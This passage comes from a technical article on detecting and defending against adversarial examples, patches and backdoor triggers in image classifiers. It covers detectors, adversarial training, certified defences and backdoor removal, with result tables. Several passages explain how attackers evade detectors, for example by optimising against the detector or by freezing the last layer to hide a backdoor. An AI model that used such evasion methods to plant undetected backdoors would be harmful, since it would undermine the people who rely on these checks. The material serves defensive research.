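where φ gives the features in the last hidden layer, the xᵢ are training images of the predicted class, and σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes 0.0001. An image that the network calls a dog, but whose features are far from those of other dogs, gets a low score.

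In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors of adversarial examples, including this one, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and bypassed all of them. An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the optimisation. If D(x) is a score that rises as an image looks more suspicious, the attacker minimises

L(θ, x + δ, t) + c · D(x + δ)

and the same gradient steps then deceive the classifier and the detector together. A single image has many perturbations that work about equally well, so the attacker can look for one that the detector accepts.

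Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tested whether detectors built for adversarial examples also work on backdoor triggers. They used four:

- **Model mutation** adds random noise to the network's weights and counts how often the label changes.
- **Activation space** predicts a label from each layer's output and looks for unusual switches between layers.
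- **Kernel density** is the score above.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** compares the distances from an image's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the predicted class.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for the Carlini-Wagner attack and the second for a backdoor.

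| Detector | Digits | Road signs | Faces, square trigger | Faces, watermark trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.849 / 0.808 |
| Activation space | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.945 / 0.957 |
| Kernel density | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.780 / 0.709 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.829 / 0.877 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

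The backdoor was easier to detect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, with one tie. The differences were largest with kernel density. A trigger has to work on every image, and Jin and colleagues argue that it therefore pushes images well past the decision boundary, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across it. With every method except activation space, the watermark trigger, which spreads over the whole image, was harder to detect than the square trigger.

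Model mutation, which adds noise to the classifier's weights, needed a different amount of noise for each attack. A little noise changes the label of many adversarial examples, because they lie so close to the decision boundary. Triggers make an image's label unusually stable, so to find backdoored images, Jin and colleagues added enough noise to change the labels of most clean images and flagged any image whose label stayed the same.

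Some detectors that catch per-input perturbations miss triggers altogether. Feature squeezing, for example, smooths an image or reduces its number of colours and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes much. These changes disrupt a per-input perturbation but hardly affect a trigger, so the confidence stays the same and the image passes.

These scores probably overstate the protection, because the standard Carlini-Wagner attack is not designed to evade a detector. Kernel density detection had already failed in 2017 against attacks designed to evade it.

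### Testing the pattern against other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed a test that uses a trigger's stability more directly. It runs while the classifier is in use:

1. Make several copies of the incoming picture.
2. Superimpose a different picture on each copy.
3. Classify the blended pictures.
4. Measure how much the answers vary, and flag the incoming picture if they vary too little.

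The measure of variation is entropy. In a simple version,

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers that go to class k. Suppose the defender blends a photograph of a dog with ten other pictures, and the classifier answers "dog" four times, "cat" three times, "lorry" twice and "ship" once. The entropy is 1.85 bits. If a picture with a trigger gets the answer "speed limit" all ten times, the entropy is zero.

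An attacker wants a trigger to override whatever else is in the picture, including any pictures the defender blends in. If it does, the classifier keeps giving the same answer across the blends, which reveals the trigger. A trigger that blending disrupts is harder to detect this way but less useful to the attacker. Gao and colleagues designed the test for backdoors, but it should also detect targeted universal patches for the same reason. It may miss faint universal perturbations. Averaging two pictures shrinks a perturbation of 10 brightness levels to 5, which may be too little to control the classifier's answer.

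A per-input perturbation easily passes the blending test. It depends on the details of the photograph it was made for, and blending changes those details. The perturbation then loses its effect, so the classifier's predictions vary as they would for a clean picture. Sample-specific triggers can pass for a similar reason. The all-to-all backdoor of Gu and colleagues can also pass, because the predicted class depends on the digit as well as the trigger and so may change when the defender blends in other digits.

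*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to find the region of a suspicious picture that contributed most to the classifier's answer. It pastes this region onto clean pictures, instead of blending in the whole picture, and counts how many of them then get the same label as the suspicious picture.

A large cut-out of a real dog could also make the classifier label other pictures "dog", partly by covering what was there. SentiNet therefore pastes a meaningless pattern of the same shape onto the clean pictures as a control. If the classifier stays confident with the meaningless pattern but changes its answer with the original region, the content of the region must be responsible. A small region that changes the answer in this way on many pictures is probably a universal patch or a trigger.

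Patches made for a single image, such as those of Karmon and colleagues, can escape this test, though plainly visible, because they usually fail on other images. In Karmon and colleagues' experiments, the gradients also often pointed to areas outside the patch. This suggests that SentiNet could cut out the wrong region, although it locates regions by a different method.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) presents TRIM, a detector that needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. It divides the picture into regions, replaces one region at a time with plausible filler, and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger and fills it in permanently. It ignores regions larger than a quarter of the picture because they are more likely to be the main object.

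| Data set | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.94% | 3.77% | 91.89% | 85.83% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten ImageNet classes) | 78.45% | 5.06% | 81.58% | 76.81% |

The figures in the table are averages over five backdoor attacks. On ImageNet-10, one of the five succeeded only 10.46% of the time before TRIM, which is about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Excluding that attack, the average success rate is 95.5% before TRIM and 4.8% after, so TRIM did better on ImageNet-10 than the table's averages indicate.

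TRIM was weakest against Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers, which still succeeded in 16.34% of attacks. To save time, it stores the features of regions it has already checked, and a trigger that changes with every image is less likely to match the stored features. In four tests with less common triggers, it wrongly flagged 2.9% to 6.2% of clean images.

Unlike STRIP and SentiNet, TRIM doesn't need the pattern to work on other pictures, so it might also catch a patch made for one image. It does little against a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture, because there is no small region to remove. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a faint fixed trigger that two of three other recent detectors mostly missed.

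### Watching the queries

An attacker with only black-box access must send the classifier many slightly different versions of one picture. A defender can detect this by looking for hundreds of near-identical pictures in a row, even if no single query looks suspicious.

A stateful detector compares each new query with a record of past ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) stores a fingerprint of each picture instead of the picture itself. To make the fingerprint, it rounds the pixel values so that very small changes disappear, hashes many overlapping stretches of the picture, and keeps a small selection of the hashes. Steps of the same attack share many hashes, while unrelated photographs share almost none, so the detector flags a query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one.

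Stateful detection can catch an attack early. The 2026 detector described in the previous section needed only a few dozen queries on average, while Square Attack may use thousands on one image. An attacker can rotate, shift or brighten each query to avoid a match, but these changes also make the classifier's answers less useful for the search. Ordinary users can cause false alarms because they sometimes send near-identical pictures, such as frames from a stationary camera.

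If the attacker computes a universal patch on another model, the classifier receives only the final images, which may share nothing but the patch. A backdoor trigger requires no search. Per-input attacks can also avoid detection methods that look for the attacker's search among the classifier's inputs, if the attacker has the classifier's weights or relies on transfer.

Searching for a universal pattern by querying the target itself would leave a clear trail of queries. In the evolutionary search of Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, for example, the classifier would receive up to 200 versions of each picture (50 patterns in each of four generations). After the search, however, the attacker could use the pattern on new pictures without further test queries.

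### Searching the model for a small trigger

A defender can also inspect a classifier before anyone attacks it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest pattern that sends images of every other class to a given label. For each label t, they look for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

L(θ, x′, t) + λ · ‖m‖₁, with x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

over a set of clean images x. This is close to the search for a universal patch, except that the mask is also free to change. The second term adds up the mask's values and so penalises large patterns. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

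In a clean model, every label should need a fairly large pattern. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one label, so the pattern for that label can be no larger than the trigger. The method then looks for a label whose pattern is unusually small:

1. Find the median of the pattern sizes.
2. Find each size's distance from that median, and take the median of these distances.
3. Multiply the result by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
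4. Divide each distance by this number, and flag any label that scores above 2 and has a smaller pattern than the median.

Suppose a classifier has five labels with pattern sizes of 100, 95, 105, 98 and 20. The median size is 98, and the distances from it are 2, 3, 7, 0 and 78. The median distance is 3, and 3 × 1.4826 is about 4.4.

| Label | Pattern size | Distance from 98 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
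| A | 100 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 95 | 3 | 0.7 |
| C | 105 | 7 | 1.6 |
| D | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 78 | 17.5 |

Only label E scores above the threshold. The method uses medians because an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which would lower its own score. In this example, the standard deviation would be about 32 and label E would score only 2.0.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models. The highest score was above 3 for each of them and below 2 for the clean versions. The recovered patterns were sometimes much smaller than the real triggers. For one face recognition model, the attacker's square had a size of 3,481, while the recovered pattern had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture. This is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found, that planting one trigger makes other patterns effective too.

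The search is slow because it must cover every label. Scanning a model that recognised 1,283 people took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely labels early. Full scans of the largest models could have taken up to 17 days.

An analogous scan for per-input perturbations would be useless. It would measure the smallest change that sends one image to each label, and Carlini and Wagner showed that in an ordinary network a very small change is enough for every label. The scan would therefore flag practically every model, clean or not. The planted label stands out in a trigger scan because one pattern must work on many images, which requires a larger change for the clean labels.

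### False alarms and missed triggers

Clean models have universal patches too, and some labels are easier to reach than others, as Karmon and colleagues' "baseball" and "volcano" patches showed. If one label in a clean model needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, Neural Cleanse will flag it. In the model with 1,283 labels, it found the planted backdoor but also flagged 23 other labels. Such warnings don't show that anybody has tampered with the model, but Wang and colleagues rightly argue that they are still useful because the flagged labels are more vulnerable than the rest.

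In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues show how small a natural pattern can be. They replaced the mask with two variables for each pixel value, one for raising it and one for lowering it, which made the search less likely to get stuck. On a clean ImageNet model, they found a pattern that altered 822 pixels and made the model classify 70% of unseen photographs of loggerhead turtles as "kangaroo". The pattern found by Neural Cleanse altered nearly 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28%.

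A pattern of 822 pixels covers 1.6% of a 224-by-224 picture, not much more than the roughly 1% covered by the triggers that Wang and colleagues planted with the *BadNets* method. But this pattern only had to work on pictures of turtles. One that worked on every class would probably have to be larger, so a scan for fully universal triggers might not flag the model.

A better search also finds triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. The backdoor attack WaNet bends the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern. On four data sets, Neural Cleanse scored the backdoored models between 1.03 and 1.74, below the detection threshold, while the method of Tao and colleagues scored them between 2.25 and 3.15, above it. The bending covers the whole picture, but the models had learned to respond to small details such as curly lines, which a compact pattern could reproduce.

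*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier methods assume a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they fail on triggers such as a change of artistic style. Sample-specific triggers also violate this assumption.

### Reading the last layer

A backdoor may also leave traces in the weights. In May 2026, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, introduced DFBScanner, which reads only the classifier's last layer and needs no images. That layer usually computes the logit for class k as

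zₖ = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

where f(x) is the image's internal features, wₖ a vector of weights and bₖ a constant. Training on poisoned images has to make the target's logit higher than all the others whenever the trigger is present. It can do this by enlarging the target's weights, changing their direction or raising its constant.

Different attacks and networks produce different changes, so DFBScanner combines up to 62 measurements for each class, such as the average weight and the length of wₖ. It flags the model if the resulting scores differ too much from the average for clean models. The class with the highest score is then the suspected target.

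The next table shows the results on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. BARBIE is another recent detector that needs no images from the user.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 45.33% | 13.81% | Minutes to more than a day |
| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% | 1.7 hours |
| DFBScanner | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1 millisecond |

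The figure for Neural Cleanse seems too low. Yu and colleagues' detection rates for the four data sets come to 58% overall. Many of the backdoors also used triggers other than patches, which Neural Cleanse was not designed to find. DFBScanner still has a much higher detection rate.

DFBScanner caught 97.22% of the 4,320 backdoored models in the full set and wrongly flagged 4.19% of the 382 clean ones. That false alarm rate is higher than in the smaller test, which matters when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models on a sharing site had backdoors, a scan with these rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 41 clean models, so only one warning in five would be correct. With the smaller test's false alarm rate, about half would be correct.

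Yu and colleagues tuned the detector on other models with the same architectures, data sets and kinds of attack, so an unfamiliar model could be harder to judge. A buyer also can't use the detector to find out whether a clean model is vulnerable to a universal patch, because it checks only for signs of tampering.

An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can avoid it much as Carlini and Wagner avoided the early detectors. Yu and colleagues first added a training penalty that kept each class's last-layer weights close to the average. DFBScanner then caught 65.0% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on road signs. Next, they took the last layer of a clean model, froze it and trained the backdoor into the earlier layers. Detection fell to 11.7% and 2.5%. Freezing the layer lowered attack success by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

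## Defences that keep the classifier correct

A car approaching a stop sign needs the right label even if a detector rejects the image as suspicious. Adversarial training is the most common way to keep a classifier correct under attack. At each training step, the defender attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly.

### Two training problems

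Against per-input perturbations, the defender looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

so the quantity to minimise is the average of each image's worst loss. Against universal perturbations, the problem becomes

min over θ of max over δ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and the quantity to minimise is the worst average loss that one shared δ can cause.

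At the same budget, the universal worst case can never exceed the per-input one, because a per-input attacker could always use the shared perturbation on every image:

max over δ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ≤ E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The toy classifier with the score x₁·x₂ shows how much per-input and universal error rates can differ. If each value can change by at most 0.3, a per-input attacker can make the classifier mislabel both P and Q, an error rate of 100%. No single change within that limit works on both, so a universal attacker can reach at most 50%.

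If 70% of images keep their correct label under every perturbation of size up to ε, no universal perturbation within that limit can push accuracy below 70%. A defence against per-input perturbations therefore also protects against universal ones, but only up to the same size. Tests of robust ImageNet classifiers often limit perturbations to 4/255, while the usual limit for universal perturbations is 10/255, so the guarantee often doesn't cover them.

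### Training against universal perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the VGG-F network. They then trained the network for five more passes over the data, adding one of the ten to each training image with 50% probability. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the fooling rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

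The method had little effect, probably because the ten perturbations stayed the same throughout each round. A network has many universal perturbations that are nearly at right angles to each other, so it can learn to resist ten of them and remain vulnerable to the rest.

Shafahi and colleagues avoid this by updating the shared perturbation δ throughout training. For each batch of images, they take one gradient step that makes δ more harmful and another that makes the weights more resistant to it. This doubles the training time, whereas per-input adversarial training with five PGD steps would need about six times as many gradient passes as ordinary training.

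They also removed most of the extra computation. A single backward pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the defender can update the weights and δ together. The order of the two updates should matter little, because a universal perturbation changes only slightly from one batch to the next. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way labelled 93.5% of clean images and 86.1% of images with a universal perturbation correctly, and training it took almost the same computation as training an ordinary network. These figures don't measure robustness to per-input attacks, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that a classifier that resists universal perturbations will also resist per-input ones.

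*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) found ordinary adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, as the inequality would suggest. But ordinary adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more than necessary, because it also prepares the network for per-input attacks. The paper's own method trains on a tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss from a universal perturbation, and it lost less clean accuracy for high robustness. Such a bound arises when small groups of images share a perturbation. The attacker then has less freedom than with one perturbation per image but more than with one for all images, so the worst-case loss lies in between.

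### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attack that researchers have reported. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 93.68% of images correctly when they were clean and 73.71% under per-input attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier's developers had added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top classifier reached 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack.

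The leading CIFAR-10 classifier comes from a 2024 paper and the leading CIFAR-100 classifier from a 2023 paper, so progress on these two tests seems to have slowed. Even on CIFAR-10, the easier test, an attacker who has the best classifier's weights can still fool it on about a quarter of images with changes that are hard to see.

These scores are also upper limits, because a better attack may later lower them. The runner-up on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but a different attack cut this to 73.10%.

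### Why the budget leaves out patches

A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 levels, while a patch can change the values beneath it by up to 255. A patch can also exceed an L2 budget. One that covers 2% of a 224-by-224 colour image replaces about 3,000 values, and changing each by 100 levels gives an L2 norm of about 5,500, well over the limit of 2,000 that is common for universal perturbations.

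Raising ε to 255 would be pointless, because the attacker could then replace the whole picture with another, and no classifier could recover the original label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) instead treats a patch as a special case of an L0 limit, which restricts how many pixels change but not by how much.

Pintor and colleagues' patches still caused many errors on a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, although they rarely made it predict the target label.

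### Certified defences and randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's label for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Unlike accuracy under AutoAttack, it cannot fall when someone invents a better attack.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for small perturbations. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label's share of all possible noisy copies is p, with p above one half. Then no change with an L2 norm below

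σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the limit is about 0.5, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The defender has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

This guarantee covers both per-input and universal perturbations. But turning one black pixel white changes the image by √3, or about 1.7, so in this example even a one-pixel patch is outside the guarantee.

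### PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) can defend any classifier against patches by covering parts of the picture until the patch is certain to be hidden. Most earlier certified defences instead limited how much of the picture each internal feature could depend on, which kept clean accuracy on ImageNet to about 55%.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but needs an upper limit on its size. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, masks of width p + s − 1 leave no position where the patch could escape all of them. On a 32-by-32 picture, for example, a 6-by-6 grid of masks 9 pixels wide, spaced at most 5 pixels apart, is enough for any patch 5 pixels wide. The method then works as follows:

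1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label, and pick out every mask that led to a different one.
3. Leave one of these masks in place, add each mask of the set as a second mask, and classify again. If every two-mask picture gets the same label as the one-mask picture, return that label.
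4. If this fails for all the masks picked out in step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Xiang and colleagues prove that the method will then return the correct label for any patched version of the picture. At least one mask, M, hides the patch completely, so the picture covered by M looks the same with or without the patch.

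- Step 1 can't return a wrong label, because the picture covered by M gets the correct one.
- Step 3 can't return a wrong label either. Whatever mask is already in place, adding M hides the patch and brings back the correct label, so the wrong label is never unanimous.
- Step 4 could return a wrong label only if that label were the most common one. But then M would be among the masks picked out in step 2, every second mask added to it would give the correct label, and step 3 would already have returned it.

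The condition concerns only the clean picture, not the patch's content. As Jacob and colleagues point out, such a guarantee is the same for an optimised attack and for random noise. It therefore applies equally to a patch designed for one picture and a patch designed for all of them.

The theorem applies to any classifier, including one with a backdoor. If the trigger is a sticker small enough for a mask to hide, and the backdoored classifier passes the two-mask test on a clean picture, the sticker can't change the result for that picture. The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger spread over the whole image.

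With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Their defence requires more computation because, with 36 masks, it usually classifies a clean picture 36 times instead of once. Checking the certificate means testing 666 pairs of masks.

### A single round of masks

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round. They arrange the masks so that at least k of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the labels for the masked images disagree, they return the label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if none does. With k = 6, they report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

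The paper's four theorems establish how many masks the coverage requires, but not that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose exactly six of 50 masks hide the patch on a picture of a dog, and those six give "dog". If the patch changes 43 of the other 44 results to "fox" and one stays "dog", then "dog" appears seven times. No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "fox".

An attacker may not be able to find a patch with this effect, but a certificate has to rule it out. The reported accuracy also rises as k falls, reaching 78.6% against a 3% patch at k = 1, where only one mask is sure to hide the patch. This trend would be strange if the accuracy measured how safe the vote is. The 75.5% is evidence that the classifier remains accurate under one mask, while PatchCleanser's lower figure is backed by a stronger proof.

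### Pictures that already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certification test needs a clean picture and its true label, so a defender can run it on a test set but not on new pictures from a camera. The defender could instead check whether all the two-mask labels match the classifier's answer for the unmasked picture. Zhou, Wei and colleagues proved in *MRCert* (October 2026) that this check always fails when an attack on a certified picture succeeds, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the answer for the unmasked picture. The defence may still return the correct label, but it can't guarantee that the label is safe.

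MRCert uses more masks to fill this gap. If the two-mask labels don't all match the original answer, it looks for a mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that label. It also issues a certificate if it finds a mask whose label stays the same when any three more masks are added. The extra masks account for the case where the incoming picture already has one patch and an attacker adds another.

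Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on patched versions of 500 ImageNet pictures. With a patch 16 pixels wide, covering 0.5% of the picture, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the pictures that had fooled the undefended classifier. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. With a patch twice as wide, MRCert certified 24.8%.

The extra masks make the test harder to pass on clean pictures. With them, certified accuracy was 57.8% for the smaller patch, against 63.5% for PatchCURE, although clean accuracy was almost the same. A certificate also assumes that the picture contains at most one patch of the stated size. It guarantees that the classifier will give the patched picture the same label as the unpatched one, but that label may be wrong.

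It is easier to guarantee that a defence will warn of an adversarial patch than to guarantee that the classifier will still label the image correctly. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) brought certified detection on ImageNet to within 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image.

### Certified traffic signs

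The two-mask condition is hard to meet when one small part of the picture determines the label. In November 2026, Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Their smaller network had an error rate of about 3% under a mask near the edge, but 50% to 59% under the four masks at the centre. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden. With that network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

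They then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. They did not change PatchCleanser itself, so its proof still applies. The table shows the results for a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The two columns on attacked signs use patches computed separately for each picture.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy | Attacked signs, no defence | Attacked signs, with PatchCleanser |
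|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small convolutional network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, PatchCleanser was slightly worse than no defence at all, because the networks misclassified the masked signs. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new training, because PatchCleanser's developers also trained their classifiers on partly covered pictures, and the normally trained networks here were not trained that way. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once, tested 2,000 signs and pasted the patches in digitally. They also aimed the patches at the undefended networks, so the last column may overstate how well the defence works, though the certified figures hold for any patch.

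### Removing a backdoor

Masking can neutralise a small trigger, but the backdoor stays in the weights. A defender can prevent the backdoor by filtering the training data, or remove it by repairing the trained model.

Poisoned images often produce unusual internal features, which data filtering uses to find them. If the class "speed limit" contains real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square, the two groups tend to lie apart in the network's later layers. The defender removes the smaller or more unusual group and trains again. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) tested two such filters on wrongly labelled poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the filters caught 82% and 100% of these images when 5% of the data was poisoned, but only 2% and 6% when 0.5% was poisoned.

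Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little longer on clean images. In the toy classifier, this would leave the backdoor intact, because x₃ is zero in those images.

Pruning targets neurons that fire only for the trigger, like those that Gu and colleagues found. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and stops when clean accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning then restores some of the lost accuracy. Pruning fails if the attacker trains the same neurons for both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

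In unlearning, the defender reconstructs a likely trigger with a search like that of Neural Cleanse, stamps it on clean images of every class, and fine-tunes the model on them with the correct labels. In the toy classifier, fine-tuning on images with x₃ = 0.2 and the label A would push the weight on x₃ back towards zero. Weng and colleagues found that unlearning cut the success rate of a sticker trigger on ImageNet from 98.1% to 2.3%, but that of a complex watermark, which is harder to reconstruct, only from 96.3% to 39.8%. Even a successful repair may leave other triggers that work.

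### How well the evidence holds up

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most of the attacks used in the tests were old ones with visible triggers and wrong labels.

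The reviewers then ran 16 defences themselves, against five attacks on four network architectures. On CIFAR-100, a repair method called NAD did best overall. It reduced attack success to about 25% and kept clean accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s on convolutional networks. On ImageNet, it severely reduced clean accuracy.

Metasift was the only defence in the comparison that worked on ImageNet. It selects training data before the model learns from it, and it held attack success to 1% or less with clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. But on CIFAR-100, it reduced clean accuracy to about 13% even when the data was not poisoned.

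Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. A defender with a known attack to test against could tune the settings, but defenders who don't know whether there is a backdoor have little to tune them on, so the default results may be closer to what they can expect.

### When one defence weakens another

Adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. Weng and colleagues stamped a small sticker on training images of the target class and left the labels correct, which is usually a weak attack. They trained one network normally and another with PGD adversarial training.

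| Data set | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 18.4% |

They found the same effect with a certified training method. On MNIST, it raised the backdoor's success from 36.3% to 92.4%.

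Their explanation is that adversarial training discourages the network from using faint cues that a small perturbation could reverse, so it has to rely on bolder features. A sticker works well as such a feature because a change of 8 brightness levels can't erase it. This explanation is probably incomplete, because adversarial training also made a much less conspicuous trigger more effective. That trigger only removed the blue from a small area, though its success rate on ImageNet rose no higher than 16.4%.

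Adversarial training had a mixed effect on backdoor defences. On ImageNet with 5% poisoning, the two data filters caught every wrongly labelled poisoned image after ordinary training, but only about half of the correctly labelled ones after adversarial training. Unlearning worked better after adversarial training, reducing the watermark's success rate to 4.0%, compared with 39.8% after ordinary training. Both comparisons change the labels as well as the training, so they don't isolate the effect of either. They still suggest that anyone who trains adversarially on images from the web shouldn't rely on a filter alone.

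An attacker who both tampers with training and changes the input can defeat defences built for only one kind of attack. AIBD, a defence presented at AAAI 2025, uses ideas from adversarial attacks to counter backdoors. When Abad and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100 with its default settings, triggers almost never worked at poisoning rates up to 1%, but the repaired networks labelled only about 3% of clean images correctly.
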